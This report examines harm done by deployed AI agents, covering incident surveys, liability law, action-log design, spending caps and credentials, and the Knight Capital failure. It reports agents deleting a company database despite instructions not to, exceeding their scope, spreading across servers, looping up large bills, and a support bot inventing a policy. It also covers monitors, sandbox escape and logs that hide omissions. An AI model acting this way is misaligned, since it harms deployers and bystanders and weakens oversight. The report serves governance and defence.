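Agents can still do a lot in thirty minutes. If the 70,000 messages were spread evenly over the week that METR and Redwood examined, the agents sent about 200 every half-hour. But half an hour is short compared with the 13 hours they spent extending their control over Hugging Face's servers, so a pause could have prevented much of the damage. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert.

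The earliest known warning inside OpenAI came in late May from a team that noticed something odd, so a rule for automated alerts might not have helped. OpenAI plans to have its new escalation process cover employees' observations as well as automated alerts, and to specify which teams must respond and who can stop a run.

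## What the damage costs and who answers for it

Nobody knows how often AI agents do unintended harm. In surveys published in 2026, the share of organisations reporting an incident ranges from 31% to 98%, partly because the surveys covered different things.

### Surveys of firms

In a Harris Poll for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, 53% of chief information officers in the UK said an agent had broken company policy in a way that affected their business or customers. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) gives the overall figure as 31%, from 685 officers in eight countries. The UK sample was probably small, since an earlier Dataiku poll of 600 officers included only 75 from the UK, according to IT Brief UK. If this poll also had 75, the margin of error on 53% is about 11 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 22-point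 gap. UK firms may have more incidents or notice more of them, or their officers may have read the question more broadly.

Some firms that answered "no" may have missed an incident. In the same poll, 68% of the UK officers said they would need more than a day to detect a malicious agent.

Other surveys define an incident differently. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) counts agents that exceeded their scope, whether or not they caused damage. Kelly's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (2026) covers research by the software company ServiceNow, and AAP (2026) carries the announcement of an Economist Enterprise survey supported by Rubrik.

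| Company behind the survey | Who answered | What counted as an incident | Share reporting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataiku | 685 chief information officers | A breach of policy that affected the business or its customers | 31% (UK: 53%) |
| Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | An agent exceeding its scope | 53% |
| ServiceNow | UK firms | An "agentic security incident" in the past year | 88% |
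| Rubrik | More than 800 people in business | A "disruptive" incident related to an agent | 98% |

All four companies sell tools for managing or securing agents, so they gain if the problem looks common. Claw Times notes that Zenity helped write the questions for its survey, although the Alliance's analysts processed the answers. Similar questions can also produce different results. A survey by the research firm EMA found that 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*).

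### Counts of incidents

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026), researchers at the data-security company Cyera, counted events rather than firms. They collected 7,246 public reports dating from September 2023 to May 2026, used Claude Opus 4.7 to filter and group them, and reviewed the results by hand. They confirmed 344 cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an autonomous system did harm without an outside attacker.

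The figure of 188 is less certain than it looks. Elsewhere the study describes the same 188 as cases involving corporate production environments, and its three categories of incident add up to 218. Some examples, such as robotaxis that froze and stranded their passengers, have little to do with agents using tools. Three cases involve a $47,000 bill, so some may be retellings of the same event. The study also states that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Railway had apparently recovered all of it a month earlier.

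Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents, but people may also have become more likely to report such incidents.

Public databases can include events that have not happened. For example, the OECD's incident monitor lists a forecast by Rubrik as an "AI hazard" in an entry called *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026). According to the entry's AI-generated explanation, the source article reports no actual harm. Counting every entry as an incident would therefore include the forecast.

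### Why there is no rate per action

To calculate a rate of harmful actions, researchers need their number and the total number of actions, for the same deployers over the same period. None of the surveys or databases gives the total.

Suppose every firm took N actions a year, and each action independently had a probability p of causing an incident. The share of firms with at least one incident would be 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table shows the value of p that would make that share 53%.

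| Actions per firm per day | Chance of an incident per action |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 48,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 480,000 |
| 250,000, close to the OpenClaw project's daily requests | 1 in 121 million |

The same survey result therefore fits rates that differ by a factor of 2,500. Such surveys also become less informative as agents do more. If the chance of an incident per action stayed at 1 in 480,000 and every firm went from 1,000 to 10,000 actions a day, the share of firms with an incident would rise from 53% to over 99.9%.

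A useful total would count actions that change something separately from those that only read. Researchers would also have to look for harm that nobody had noticed, for example by checking a random sample of actions. When harm is rare, the sample has to be large. To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in 100,000 does harm, a firm would have to check about 300,000 actions and find no harm in any. At 1.5 minutes each, the checks would take 7,500 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person.

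### Types of loss

The most common type of damage differs between survey responses and public reports. A second Cloud Security Alliance survey, with the company Token Security, found that agents had caused a cybersecurity incident at 65% of organisations in the previous year. Data exposure was the most common consequence, at 61%, followed by operational disruption at 43%, while 35% reported financial losses, according to Claw Times. In Cyera's collection of public reports, exposure accounts for only 22 of the 218 categorised cases, while deletion accounts for 65. Public reports probably understate exposure, as Halamish and Tokarev also suspect, because a firm can hide a leak more easily than an outage.

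The table combines examples from their study with cases from earlier sections.

| Loss | Example | Is it recoverable? |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | A loop that made 2.3 million calls to paid software in a weekend | Only if the seller agrees to a refund |
| Lost or corrupted data | Deleted databases, or invented records that pass for real ones | Usually, if a separate backup exists and someone notices in time |
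| Interrupted service | A 13-hour outage of an Amazon cost-analysis system | The service is, but lost sales may not be |
| Exposed information | Leaked passwords and customer records | The owner can change a password but can't make a customer's details secret again |
| Investigation | OpenAI's search of its old records | Only if an insurer or another party pays |
| Harm to people who never used the agent | Drivers whose car-rental bookings had disappeared | Sometimes, through compensation |

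Direct losses range from trivial to severe. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* describes a columnist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find the cheapest eggs, but the agent spent $31.43 on a grocery order. A trading agent in Halamish and Tokarev's collection lost 62% of its capital in 17 days.

Some losses remain after a mistake is corrected. A support bot at Cursor invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device, and an employee corrected it three hours later. By then the claim had spread widely and the company had lost subscriptions, according to Cohesity.

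### Three problems from agency law

Agency law sets out what an agent, who acts on another person's behalf, owes the principal, who gives the instructions. US common law doesn't currently recognise a computer program as an agent in this sense and treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it. The legal scholar Noam Kolt therefore uses agency law in *Governing AI Agents* (2026) to analyse the problems of AI agents, without assuming that the law's rules apply to them.

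A deployer may not know beforehand whether an agent can do a specialised job, or afterwards whether it did the job well. The law requires a human agent to tell their principal about important facts that the agent knows or should know. This duty is hard to apply to an AI agent because researchers can't reliably determine what a model "knows".

Instructions leave gaps that an agent has to fill using its discretion. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. The user doesn't say which website to use, which customers to target or how to market the products. A human agent has to interpret such instructions reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification, but each question uses up some of the time the principal hoped to save.

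The duty of loyalty requires a human agent to act for the principal's benefit and not to use the principal's confidential information for other purposes. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But an agent could serve someone other than its user, for example by passing on confidential information for marketing or for training new models.

Subagents add to all three problems. A human agent can usually appoint a subagent only if the principal consents or an emergency makes it necessary. Kolt asks when an AI agent should have this power, and whether its subagents should report to the person who gave the original instructions or only to the agent that started them.

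Employers use pay and penalties to influence employees, but a model has no personal need for money. Developers could try to make an agent care about its own resources, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Incentives also do little to fix incompetence. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Claude was told to run an office vending machine at a profit and repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost, a mistake that a share of the profits would not have corrected.

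Scale weakens incentives further. Dismissing a careless employee removes one source of mistakes, but replacing an agent with another copy of the same model leaves the weakness in place. Agents can also take thousands of actions before anyone imposes a penalty.

The speed and scale of AI agents also make monitoring them costly. Kolt adds that people may struggle to judge unexpected actions, or business decisions with no clear standard of success.

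### Who is legally responsible

Penalties don't work on an AI agent itself, so the law has to influence the people and companies responsible for it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars for negligent misrepresentation. The ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot's statement rather than an action an agent took with a tool.

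Treating AI agents like human agents could help deployers avoid liability for runaway actions. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who points out that a principal isn't liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority.

Negligence law may make it harder for deployers to avoid liability. Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that deployers should now foresee that agents may exceed their instructions, because such incidents are already on the public record. In their view, a deployer could be liable even if nobody predicted the exact action. This argument extends older negligence cases to agents, and courts may not accept it. The paper also promotes its authors' own system for registering agents.

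Companies that supply AI may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a US federal court let a claim proceed that a vendor of job-screening software had acted as an employer's agent, without deciding whether the vendor was liable. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, will test whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. In *Challenges in Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) listed two broader open questions: whether an agent's actions bind its user to a contract, and how users, developers and intermediaries should share liability for harm.

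Most of the EU AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and many agents are not high-risk. Legislators have postponed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. *Regulating AI Agents* also identifies a "many hands" problem, in which several companies may each control only part of an agent.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries and damage to private property and data, but not the loss of data that a business uses for its work.

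### Contracts and insurance

Contracts can leave the deployer to bear most of a loss. Software vendors commonly limit their liability to the fees a customer paid over a set period, often 12 months, and exclude lost profits. Under a 12-month limit, a firm that pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400 from the vendor after an agent causes a $50,000 loss. The limit doesn't bind outsiders who never agreed to it, so they could still sue either company.

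Insurance may not cover the rest of the damage. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies for harm caused by generative AI. Firms whose insurers adopt these exclusions may need separate cover. Insurers will struggle to price that cover until they know how often agents cause harm and how large the losses could be.

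### Would liability make deployers careful?

Liability works best when the victim can identify the deployer, prove the harm and collect compensation. Suppose a $20,000 safeguard would reduce the yearly chance of a $5 million loss to outsiders from 2% to 0.5%. It would prevent an expected $75,000 of harm a year, so it is worth buying. But the deployer's saving depends on how much of that harm it expects to pay for.

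| Situation | Deployer's expected saving | Would it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| It always pays in full | $75,000 | Yes |
| Victims trace the agent in only one case in five | $15,000 | No |
| It can pay no more than $1 million | $15,000 | No |

It can be hard to trace an agent even when its actions are public, as it was with many of the agents' posts on the open web. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it. It can also be hard to hold anyone responsible when each person loses only a little. If an agent overcharges 100,000 people by $10 each, the total harm is $1 million, but few of them would sue individually.

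Courts could compensate for untraced cases by increasing the damages in traced ones. If victims trace one case in five, raising damages from $5 million to $25 million would restore the deployer's full incentive to prevent harm, but only if it could pay that much. Compulsory insurance would help with deployers that can't pay, provided insurers charged less to those with better safeguards. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, could discourage firms from using agents at all if they can't insure against it.

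Liability adds less incentive to prevent damage when the deployer already bears the loss. The financial-services company whose agent got stuck in a loop faced a $50,000 bill, and PocketOS's business depended on the database its agent deleted. Both firms had strong reasons to prevent the damage even without the threat of a lawsuit, but PocketOS had not realised how much its access token allowed.

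## Action logs

An action log is a record of what an agent did, when, on whose authority and with what result. Victims and courts need logs to trace harm to a deployer, and deployers need them to find out what went wrong. The people who read a log usually didn't see the agent act, so the entries have to make sense to someone who wasn't there.

### Tracing a refund to a person

Suppose Dana Reyes, who manages returns for an online shop, tells an agent to process the day's returns. The agent starts a subagent to handle refunds, and the subagent pays a customer $84. The table shows what the log entry for that payment should contain.

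| Field | Sample entry | What a stranger could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task and entry number | Task K-7, entry 12 | Which other entries belong to the same task |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:03:07 UTC | Whether the approval came before the payment |
| Agent and version | refund-subagent 2.1 | Which software to fix or switch off |
| Delegated by | returns-agent, acting for Dana Reyes (record D-40) | Whose task it was |
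| Credential | Token T-97: refunds up to $100, valid until 14:30 | What the subagent had permission to do |
| Tool and arguments | issue_refund: order 5521, $84, card ending 1142 | Who received the money, and how much |
| Result | Paid, refund R-330 | Whether the money left the shop's account |
| Approval | A-118: Reyes, 14:02:40, order 5521, $84 | Whether a person agreed to this payment |

An investigator can trace the refund to record D-40, in which returns-agent gave the subagent permission to issue refunds. That record points to the instruction from Reyes that began task K-7. Reyes also approved the payment, so Reyes is the person to ask about it, though the log doesn't establish who is legally liable.

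*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a similar structure, with linked records of users' instructions, agents' actions, delegations and changes in permission. In its example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

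The approval has to include the details of the action. If Reyes had approved only "a refund for order 5521", the log would not show whether Reyes had agreed to $84 or $840. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that even a precise approval doesn't show what the person understood when giving it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers also log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. This could help an investigator understand why an agent issued an unusual refund, but a model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than the refund itself.

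### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Logs work better alongside other sources of information. Chan and colleagues examined three ways to make agents more visible: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

An agent identifier shows that an output came from an agent, for example through a header in a refund request to a payment company. It can identify the particular agent or show only that an agent was involved. The deployer can attach an "agent card" with details such as who runs the agent, which tools it can use and what incidents it has had. The payment company could use the card to reject agents that don't meet its security standards.

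Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen, so it could pause a suspicious refund before the money leaves. It doesn't require anyone to store the data, which suits business customers who want their information kept private. But it can catch only what a monitor can recognise immediately, such as a broken rule, a leak of sensitive data or unusually heavy use.

Activity logs help people reconstruct events, including harm that builds up slowly. For example, bias in a hiring agent may become clear only after it has handled many applicants, so the log may have to be kept after the agent is no longer in use. Chan and colleagues suggest that both the deployer and the company that provides a tool keep logs. The deployer can record how the tool's output affected the agent's next steps, and the provider can record what the tool itself did.

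All three measures are easiest to apply when a company runs the agent for its users. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers can leave out the identifier and keep no log. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computing power could watch for large deployments of this kind, but small ones would be harder to notice.

### Common log formats

Investigators can combine logs from several companies much more easily if the companies record the same things in the same way. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, has a format for agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for an agent's name, version and identifier, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers individual tool calls.

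*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) contains another proposal. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has adopted the draft. The table compares the OpenTelemetry format with the minimum the draft requires.

| Part of the refund entry | OpenTelemetry | Kasselman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
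| Agent | Yes, if available | Required |
| Person or agent that delegated the task | No field in the tool-call record | Required, if there is one |
| Tool | Recommended | Required |
| Arguments, such as the amount | Only if the deployer turns them on | Not in the minimum |
| Result | Only if the deployer turns it on | Not in the minimum |
| Approval | No field in the tool-call record | The authorisation decision is required |

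By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out the arguments and results of tool calls because they may contain sensitive information. The shop's log could therefore show that the subagent used the refund tool but not how much it paid or to whom. A deployer that wants to investigate refunds has to turn on the recording of arguments and results before anything goes wrong.

Log formats are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, noted in May that OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI were still in development and that every recent release had changed them. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a rival format with mandatory fields for an agent's identity, the type of action and its outcome.

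In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks how to give agents identities separate from people's and how to tie each action to a person's authorisation. It suggests building on existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a user give software limited access without sharing a password. The project would start with agents inside businesses and exclude unknown agents from outside.

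*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's paper drew more than 600 formal responses. But the NIST paper only proposes a practical guide, so firms can't yet follow it as a standard. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that leave other controls incomplete.

### Who should write the log

An agent's harness usually writes the log, so a fault in the harness can also corrupt the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks. The model found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework, and a second model reached the same conclusion.

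Action logs can be wrong without anyone meaning to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepted only one tool request at a time. When a model's reply contained several, the harness rejected them all and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Logs from 19 of 28 runs were missing rejected replies, yet each log looked complete.

Many developers protect logs with a *hash chain*. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. But an intact chain doesn't show that what the harness wrote was true. Dai and colleagues made a harness leave out a message in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others, and its hash chain passed the check in all 28.

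A separate program that keeps its own record makes such errors much easier to find. The researchers placed one such program where the harness exchanges messages with the model, and another where the harness runs programs and changes files. They then compared these records with the harness's log. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In a test on other runs, AI models were given only the harness's log. The model that best distinguished altered logs from unaltered ones noticed 49% of alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of unaltered logs.

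A payment gateway, a server that every payment request has to pass through, is the natural place to log the refund. It receives the real amount and destination, even if the agent reports something else. The shop should store the gateway's log where neither agent has permission to change it. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over an agent could erase the evidence, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns.

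In Zhao's invented example, an agent log with a valid signature lists three emails, but the mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth email outside its normal path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. An investigator could tell which of these happened if the gateway also recorded which program sent each message.

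A gateway can't record actions that bypass it, such as a command that deletes files on the agent's own computer. The shop could also alter the logs if it controls all of them, so an outsider needs a copy that somebody else holds to check them against. Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched their own record. Their tests covered only five harnesses, on tasks that took up to seven minutes, so they don't show how well the method works on agents that run for days.

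### The EU's logging duties

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

*Regulating AI Agents* explains that a system can be high-risk under Article 6 because of its intended use or because it is part of a regulated product. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment that postponed these duties, set a separate date for each group.

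| System | Example | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| One intended for a use listed in Annex III | An agent that decides who gets a university place | 2 December 2027 |
| A product covered by Annex I, or a safety component of one | An agent that controls a safety function in such a product | 2 August 2028 |
| Other systems | The shop's refund agent | No duty under these articles |

Other laws may still require records. Kühlewind and Birkholz cite US accounting rules and EU payment rules, which require firms to be able to show who authorised a transaction.

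Article 12 specifies which fields a log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. For other systems, it gives only the purposes the logs must serve, such as detecting risks and monitoring how the system operates. Zhao objects that the article doesn't specify which records would prove a particular claim, such as the claim that a person approves every payment. Detailed standards may help, but the international and European standards on AI logging were still awaiting approval in September 2026.

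Six months may also be too short. If a hiring agent's bias takes two years to become clear, a firm that keeps each log for only six months will have lost the first 18 months of evidence.

### The limits of logging

Logging an agent's action doesn't prevent it. A perfect log entry for the PocketOS deletion would have shown which token the agent used, but the agent would still have deleted the database. Logs can help prevent the next incident if someone reads them and changes the agent's access.

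Logs also grow with the number of actions. At roughly four characters a token, saving every request from the OpenClaw project's agents in full would take about 79 gigabytes a day. Much of that text repeats earlier requests, so a firm could save space by storing only what is new. Keeping a second, independent log takes up more space. In Dai and colleagues' test, the second log was 2.78 times the size of the records it checked, though more efficient storage would have reduced this to 1.08 times.

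A complete log is also a valuable target for thieves, because it can contain customers' details, confidential documents and information about credentials. OpenTelemetry recommends storing sensitive content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the log. Shi and DiFranzo propose showing each reader only what that reader needs. An auditor would see the credentials' permissions and any overrides, while a customer would see the action that affected them, the reason given for it, the company responsible and how to seek a remedy. Deleting details early also protects privacy, but it may destroy evidence that a victim needs.

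### Choosing what to read

Logs help only if someone reads them, and OpenAI's search through 50 petabytes of old records shows how expensive it can be to read them late. A firm can read every entry, a random sample, or only the entries that a rule flags (triggered review).

The table assumes that a firm's agents take 10,000 actions a day, five of which are harmful, and that a person needs 1.5 minutes to read each entry. The rule in the last row has an 80% chance of flagging each harmful action and a 1% chance of flagging each harmless one.

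| Method | Entries read | Reading time | Chance of reading at least one harmful entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 250 hours | 100% |
| Random 10% | 1,000 | 25 hours | 41% |
| Random 1% | 100 | 2.5 hours | 4.9% |
| Triggered review | About 104 | 2.6 hours | Over 99.9% |

With a 1% sample, each harmful action has a 99% chance of going unread, so the chance of missing all five is 0.99^5, or 95.1%. To have a 95% chance of reading at least one, the firm would have to read about 45% of the log. The reader also has to recognise that the action is harmful, so the real chance of finding one is lower under every method.

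Triggered review does far better here for almost the same work, but only because the rule suits the problem. A rule that flags refunds above $500 would never flag an $84 refund, even if the subagent wrongly paid out five of them a day. A 1% sample would take about 20 days, on average, to include one.

It also matters whether the firm samples single entries or whole tasks. If all five bad refunds belong to one task, a 1% sample of whole tasks has only a 1% chance of including them. But if that task is sampled, the reader will see all five together and might notice that the subagent paid the same customer repeatedly, which no single entry would show.

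Combining triggered review with a 1% random sample would take the firm in the table about five hours of reading a day. When reviewers find a new kind of mistake in the sample, the firm can write a rule for it and search older entries for more cases.

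## Limits on what an agent may do and spend

An *authority limit* restricts what an agent can reach, change, spend or start. It can prevent damage, while logs help people after the damage is done. Software outside the model enforces the limit, so it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

Instructing a model not to do something does not prevent it from doing it. PocketOS's agent deleted the company's database despite instructions to avoid destructive commands. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends that deployers use access controls to make a tool unavailable instead of telling the model not to use it.

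| Limit | What enforces it | What happens at the limit | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credential | The service that receives the request | The service refuses | Someone has to work out the right permissions and renew them |
| Isolated environment | The operating system and network rules | Files and websites outside are out of reach | Tasks that need outside data or tools fail |
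| Read-only access | The database or service | It refuses the change | Someone else has to make the change |
| Cap on money, calls, time or subagents | The harness or a gateway | The next action doesn't run | Some legitimate jobs stop unfinished |
| Delay | The service that makes the change | The change waits, and someone can cancel it | Urgent work waits too |
| Backup | A separate storage system | Nothing stops, but the owner can restore an old copy | Storage, and any work done since the last copy |

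### Credentials that fit the task

A service checks an agent's credential, such as a password or an access token, to decide what the agent may do. IMDA recommends credentials that cover only what the task needs, expire after a set time or at the end of the session, and can't be passed to another agent. As a rule of thumb, people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

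A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. A token that expired an hour after PocketOS created it might have too, because it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. But expiry alone is weak protection. An agent that takes 40 actions an hour can take 20 with a token that lasts 30 minutes, and a single action may be enough to do the damage.

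Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, describes a much tighter credential in one of the framework's case studies. Before each month's payroll, the human resources director issues the payroll agent a credential that lists which employees' records it can use, the limits on expense claims and the most it can transfer in total, which is the sum of base salaries plus a margin. A protected part of the computer's hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything it doesn't allow. Salaries and bank details stay inside that hardware, and the agent receives only reference codes, so it can't leak bank details.

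Even this ceiling would miss some mistakes. If base salaries come to $1 million and the margin is 5%, the hardware would block a transfer of $1.2 million. But the ceiling alone would not stop a $40,000 overpayment or a transfer of the correct total to the wrong people.

Narrow credentials are harder to design when an agent serves many people. Most current systems give fixed permissions to one user, as IMDA points out, while an agent may act for several users with different permissions or start subagents. The agent could then show one user information that only another is allowed to see. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested an agent at the property company City Developments for this problem. Its testers logged in with restricted accounts, asked increasingly indirect questions about other parts of the business, such as a hotel's revenue, and compared the answers with those that authorised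 accounts received.

### Isolated environments and read-only access

Isolation can combine a sandbox with network rules that determine which other systems an agent can contact. The drug company MSD also isolates agents that come with software it buys. By default, they can work only inside their vendor's product. This prevents actions that span several systems, which perhaps no vendor has fully tested, but it also rules out any task that requires such actions.

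Isolating agents can be inconvenient enough to deter people from doing it. Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) first gave coding agents only to its own staff, kept the agents away from critical systems and didn't let them connect to external tool servers. It then tried a design in which agents could reach approved servers from isolated environments on developers' machines. Those environments were complicated to set up, so GovTech switched to the sandboxes built into the coding tools, with a managed gateway where one was available. Sandboxes can also save time, because an agent inside one can run some commands without asking a person for approval.

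In 2023 Shavit and colleagues doubted that existing sandboxes could contain highly capable agents. OpenAI's experience with its internal package service in 2026 supports that doubt. Ordinary agents may be easier to contain, but any connection an agent needs for its work could also let it out of the sandbox.

Churchill argues that the accounting agent needed only read access to the ledger and, at most, a way to propose corrections for a person or a second check to apply. This limit would have protected live transactions, but it would not have prevented the bill, which came from calls to a paid tool. Having a person check the corrections also creates work. If an agent proposes 200 a day and each takes 1.5 minutes to check, that person spends five hours a day on them.

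Deployers may also need to limit what an agent can read, to prevent leaks. Stability Solutions, which builds systems for recording data, gives its internal agents as much information as possible because they coordinate work between teams. Its public-facing agent receives only data that other agents have selected, so this protection depends partly on a model's judgement about what is confidential.

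### Caps that halt and alerts that report

A cap on calls would have prevented most of the accounting agent's bill. Each call cost about $3.30, so a cap of 500 calls would have stopped the agent at about $1,700. An alert at the same point would have saved much less, because a person would have had to see it and respond. The figures in the table are based on a run of a full hour at 250 calls a minute.

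| Control | Calls made | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15,000 | $50,000 |
| Alert at 500 calls; someone stops the agent 30 minutes later | 8,000 | $26,700 |
| Alert at 500 calls; someone stops the agent 10 minutes later | 3,000 | $10,000 |
| Cap of 500 calls | 500 | $1,700 |

Churchill recommends checking the budget before each paid action. If the next call would exceed it, the call doesn't run, the agent halts and the system pages a person. A billing dashboard can't do this because it shows money the agent has already spent.

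A cap on an agent's calls or spending has to include calls in progress. Suppose the cap is 500 calls, and an agent has finished 450 and has another 100 under way. A harness that counts only finished calls would allow more, although the agent has already started 550. The harness can avoid the same problem with a spending cap by deducting each call's highest possible price before sending it and returning any unspent amount afterwards.

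A cap will also stop some legitimate jobs. Suppose the firm runs 1,000 ledger jobs a month, five of them need more than 500 calls, and a person takes 15 minutes to check each of those five and let it continue. The checks would take 15 hours a year and cost $1,800 at $120 an hour. The cap would save about $48,000 if the accounting incident happened again, so it would be worth having if such an incident happened more than once every 27 years. The firm would want a higher cap if the delays were expensive or if far more jobs needed extra calls.

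A limit on calls per minute stops a fast loop early, while a limit on total spending also stops a slow one. Shavit and colleagues suggest a time limit after which the agent pauses until a person reauthorises it. That would suit an agent left running overnight, but it would interrupt long jobs that are going well. A cap on subagents should cover the total number as well as how many each agent can start.

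Cyber Sierra, a compliance-software company, limits retries by its agent that fills in security questionnaires. Automatic checks score each answer, and the system ends the run if an answer hasn't passed after three rounds. A similar rule could have stopped the accounting agent after a few failures, before the 500-call cap applied.

Alerts are still useful when stopping the agent would do more harm than waiting. IMDA recommends deciding in advance how to respond to each kind of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may pause the agent until a person has looked at it. If nobody who can approve an action is reachable, the system should refuse the action by default.

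### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Years before companies used AI agents, an automated trading system at the US broker Knight Capital ran out of control. On 1 August 2012, it sent millions of unintended orders to the stock markets in about 45 minutes, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the missing limits.

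Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the markets. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old function, which was still on the eighth server. In 2005, Knight had moved the function's code for counting completed trades, and it had not retested the function since. When customers' orders arrived with the setting on, the eighth server kept sending smaller orders long after it should have stopped, turning 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

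Knight did have limits, but they couldn't stop the router:

- The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders.
- Some trading groups had limits on their positions. These ignored orders that were still outstanding, and no automatic limit covered the whole firm.
- The main monitoring program showed positions only after the trades. It sent no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

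Knight's senior staff saw unwanted positions growing when the market opened. The positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, counting both shares Knight bought and shares it sold without owning them. If they grew at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic block could have acted in that time, but a person watching a screen could not.

Knight's staff made the problem worse. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent 97 emails mentioning an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

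The SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which it had adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block two kinds of order before they reach the market:

1. Orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, past a preset credit or capital threshold.
2. Orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders. The controls must consider orders individually or over a short period.

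A monitoring program that shows trades after they happen therefore doesn't satisfy the rule, however closely people watch it. Brokers must also review their controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify the controls every year. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

The rule already applied when Knight failed, so requiring limits by law doesn't ensure that they work. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, mostly by listing its existing controls and confirming that these worked as intended. They hadn't asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

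### Where the trading comparison fails

The comparison works best for agents that make payments or use paid services. A payment gateway can add up dollars much as a broker adds up orders, and it can refuse the next payment before the money leaves. Knight lacked a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. An online shop could similarly compare the refunds its agent pays with the returns the shop has received.

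Other agent actions are harder to add up than stock orders. Every stock order has a price and a quantity, so a broker can apply one formula to all of them, but deleting a database, emailing a customer and changing a password have no common unit. A cap on spending or calls would therefore not have saved PocketOS's database.

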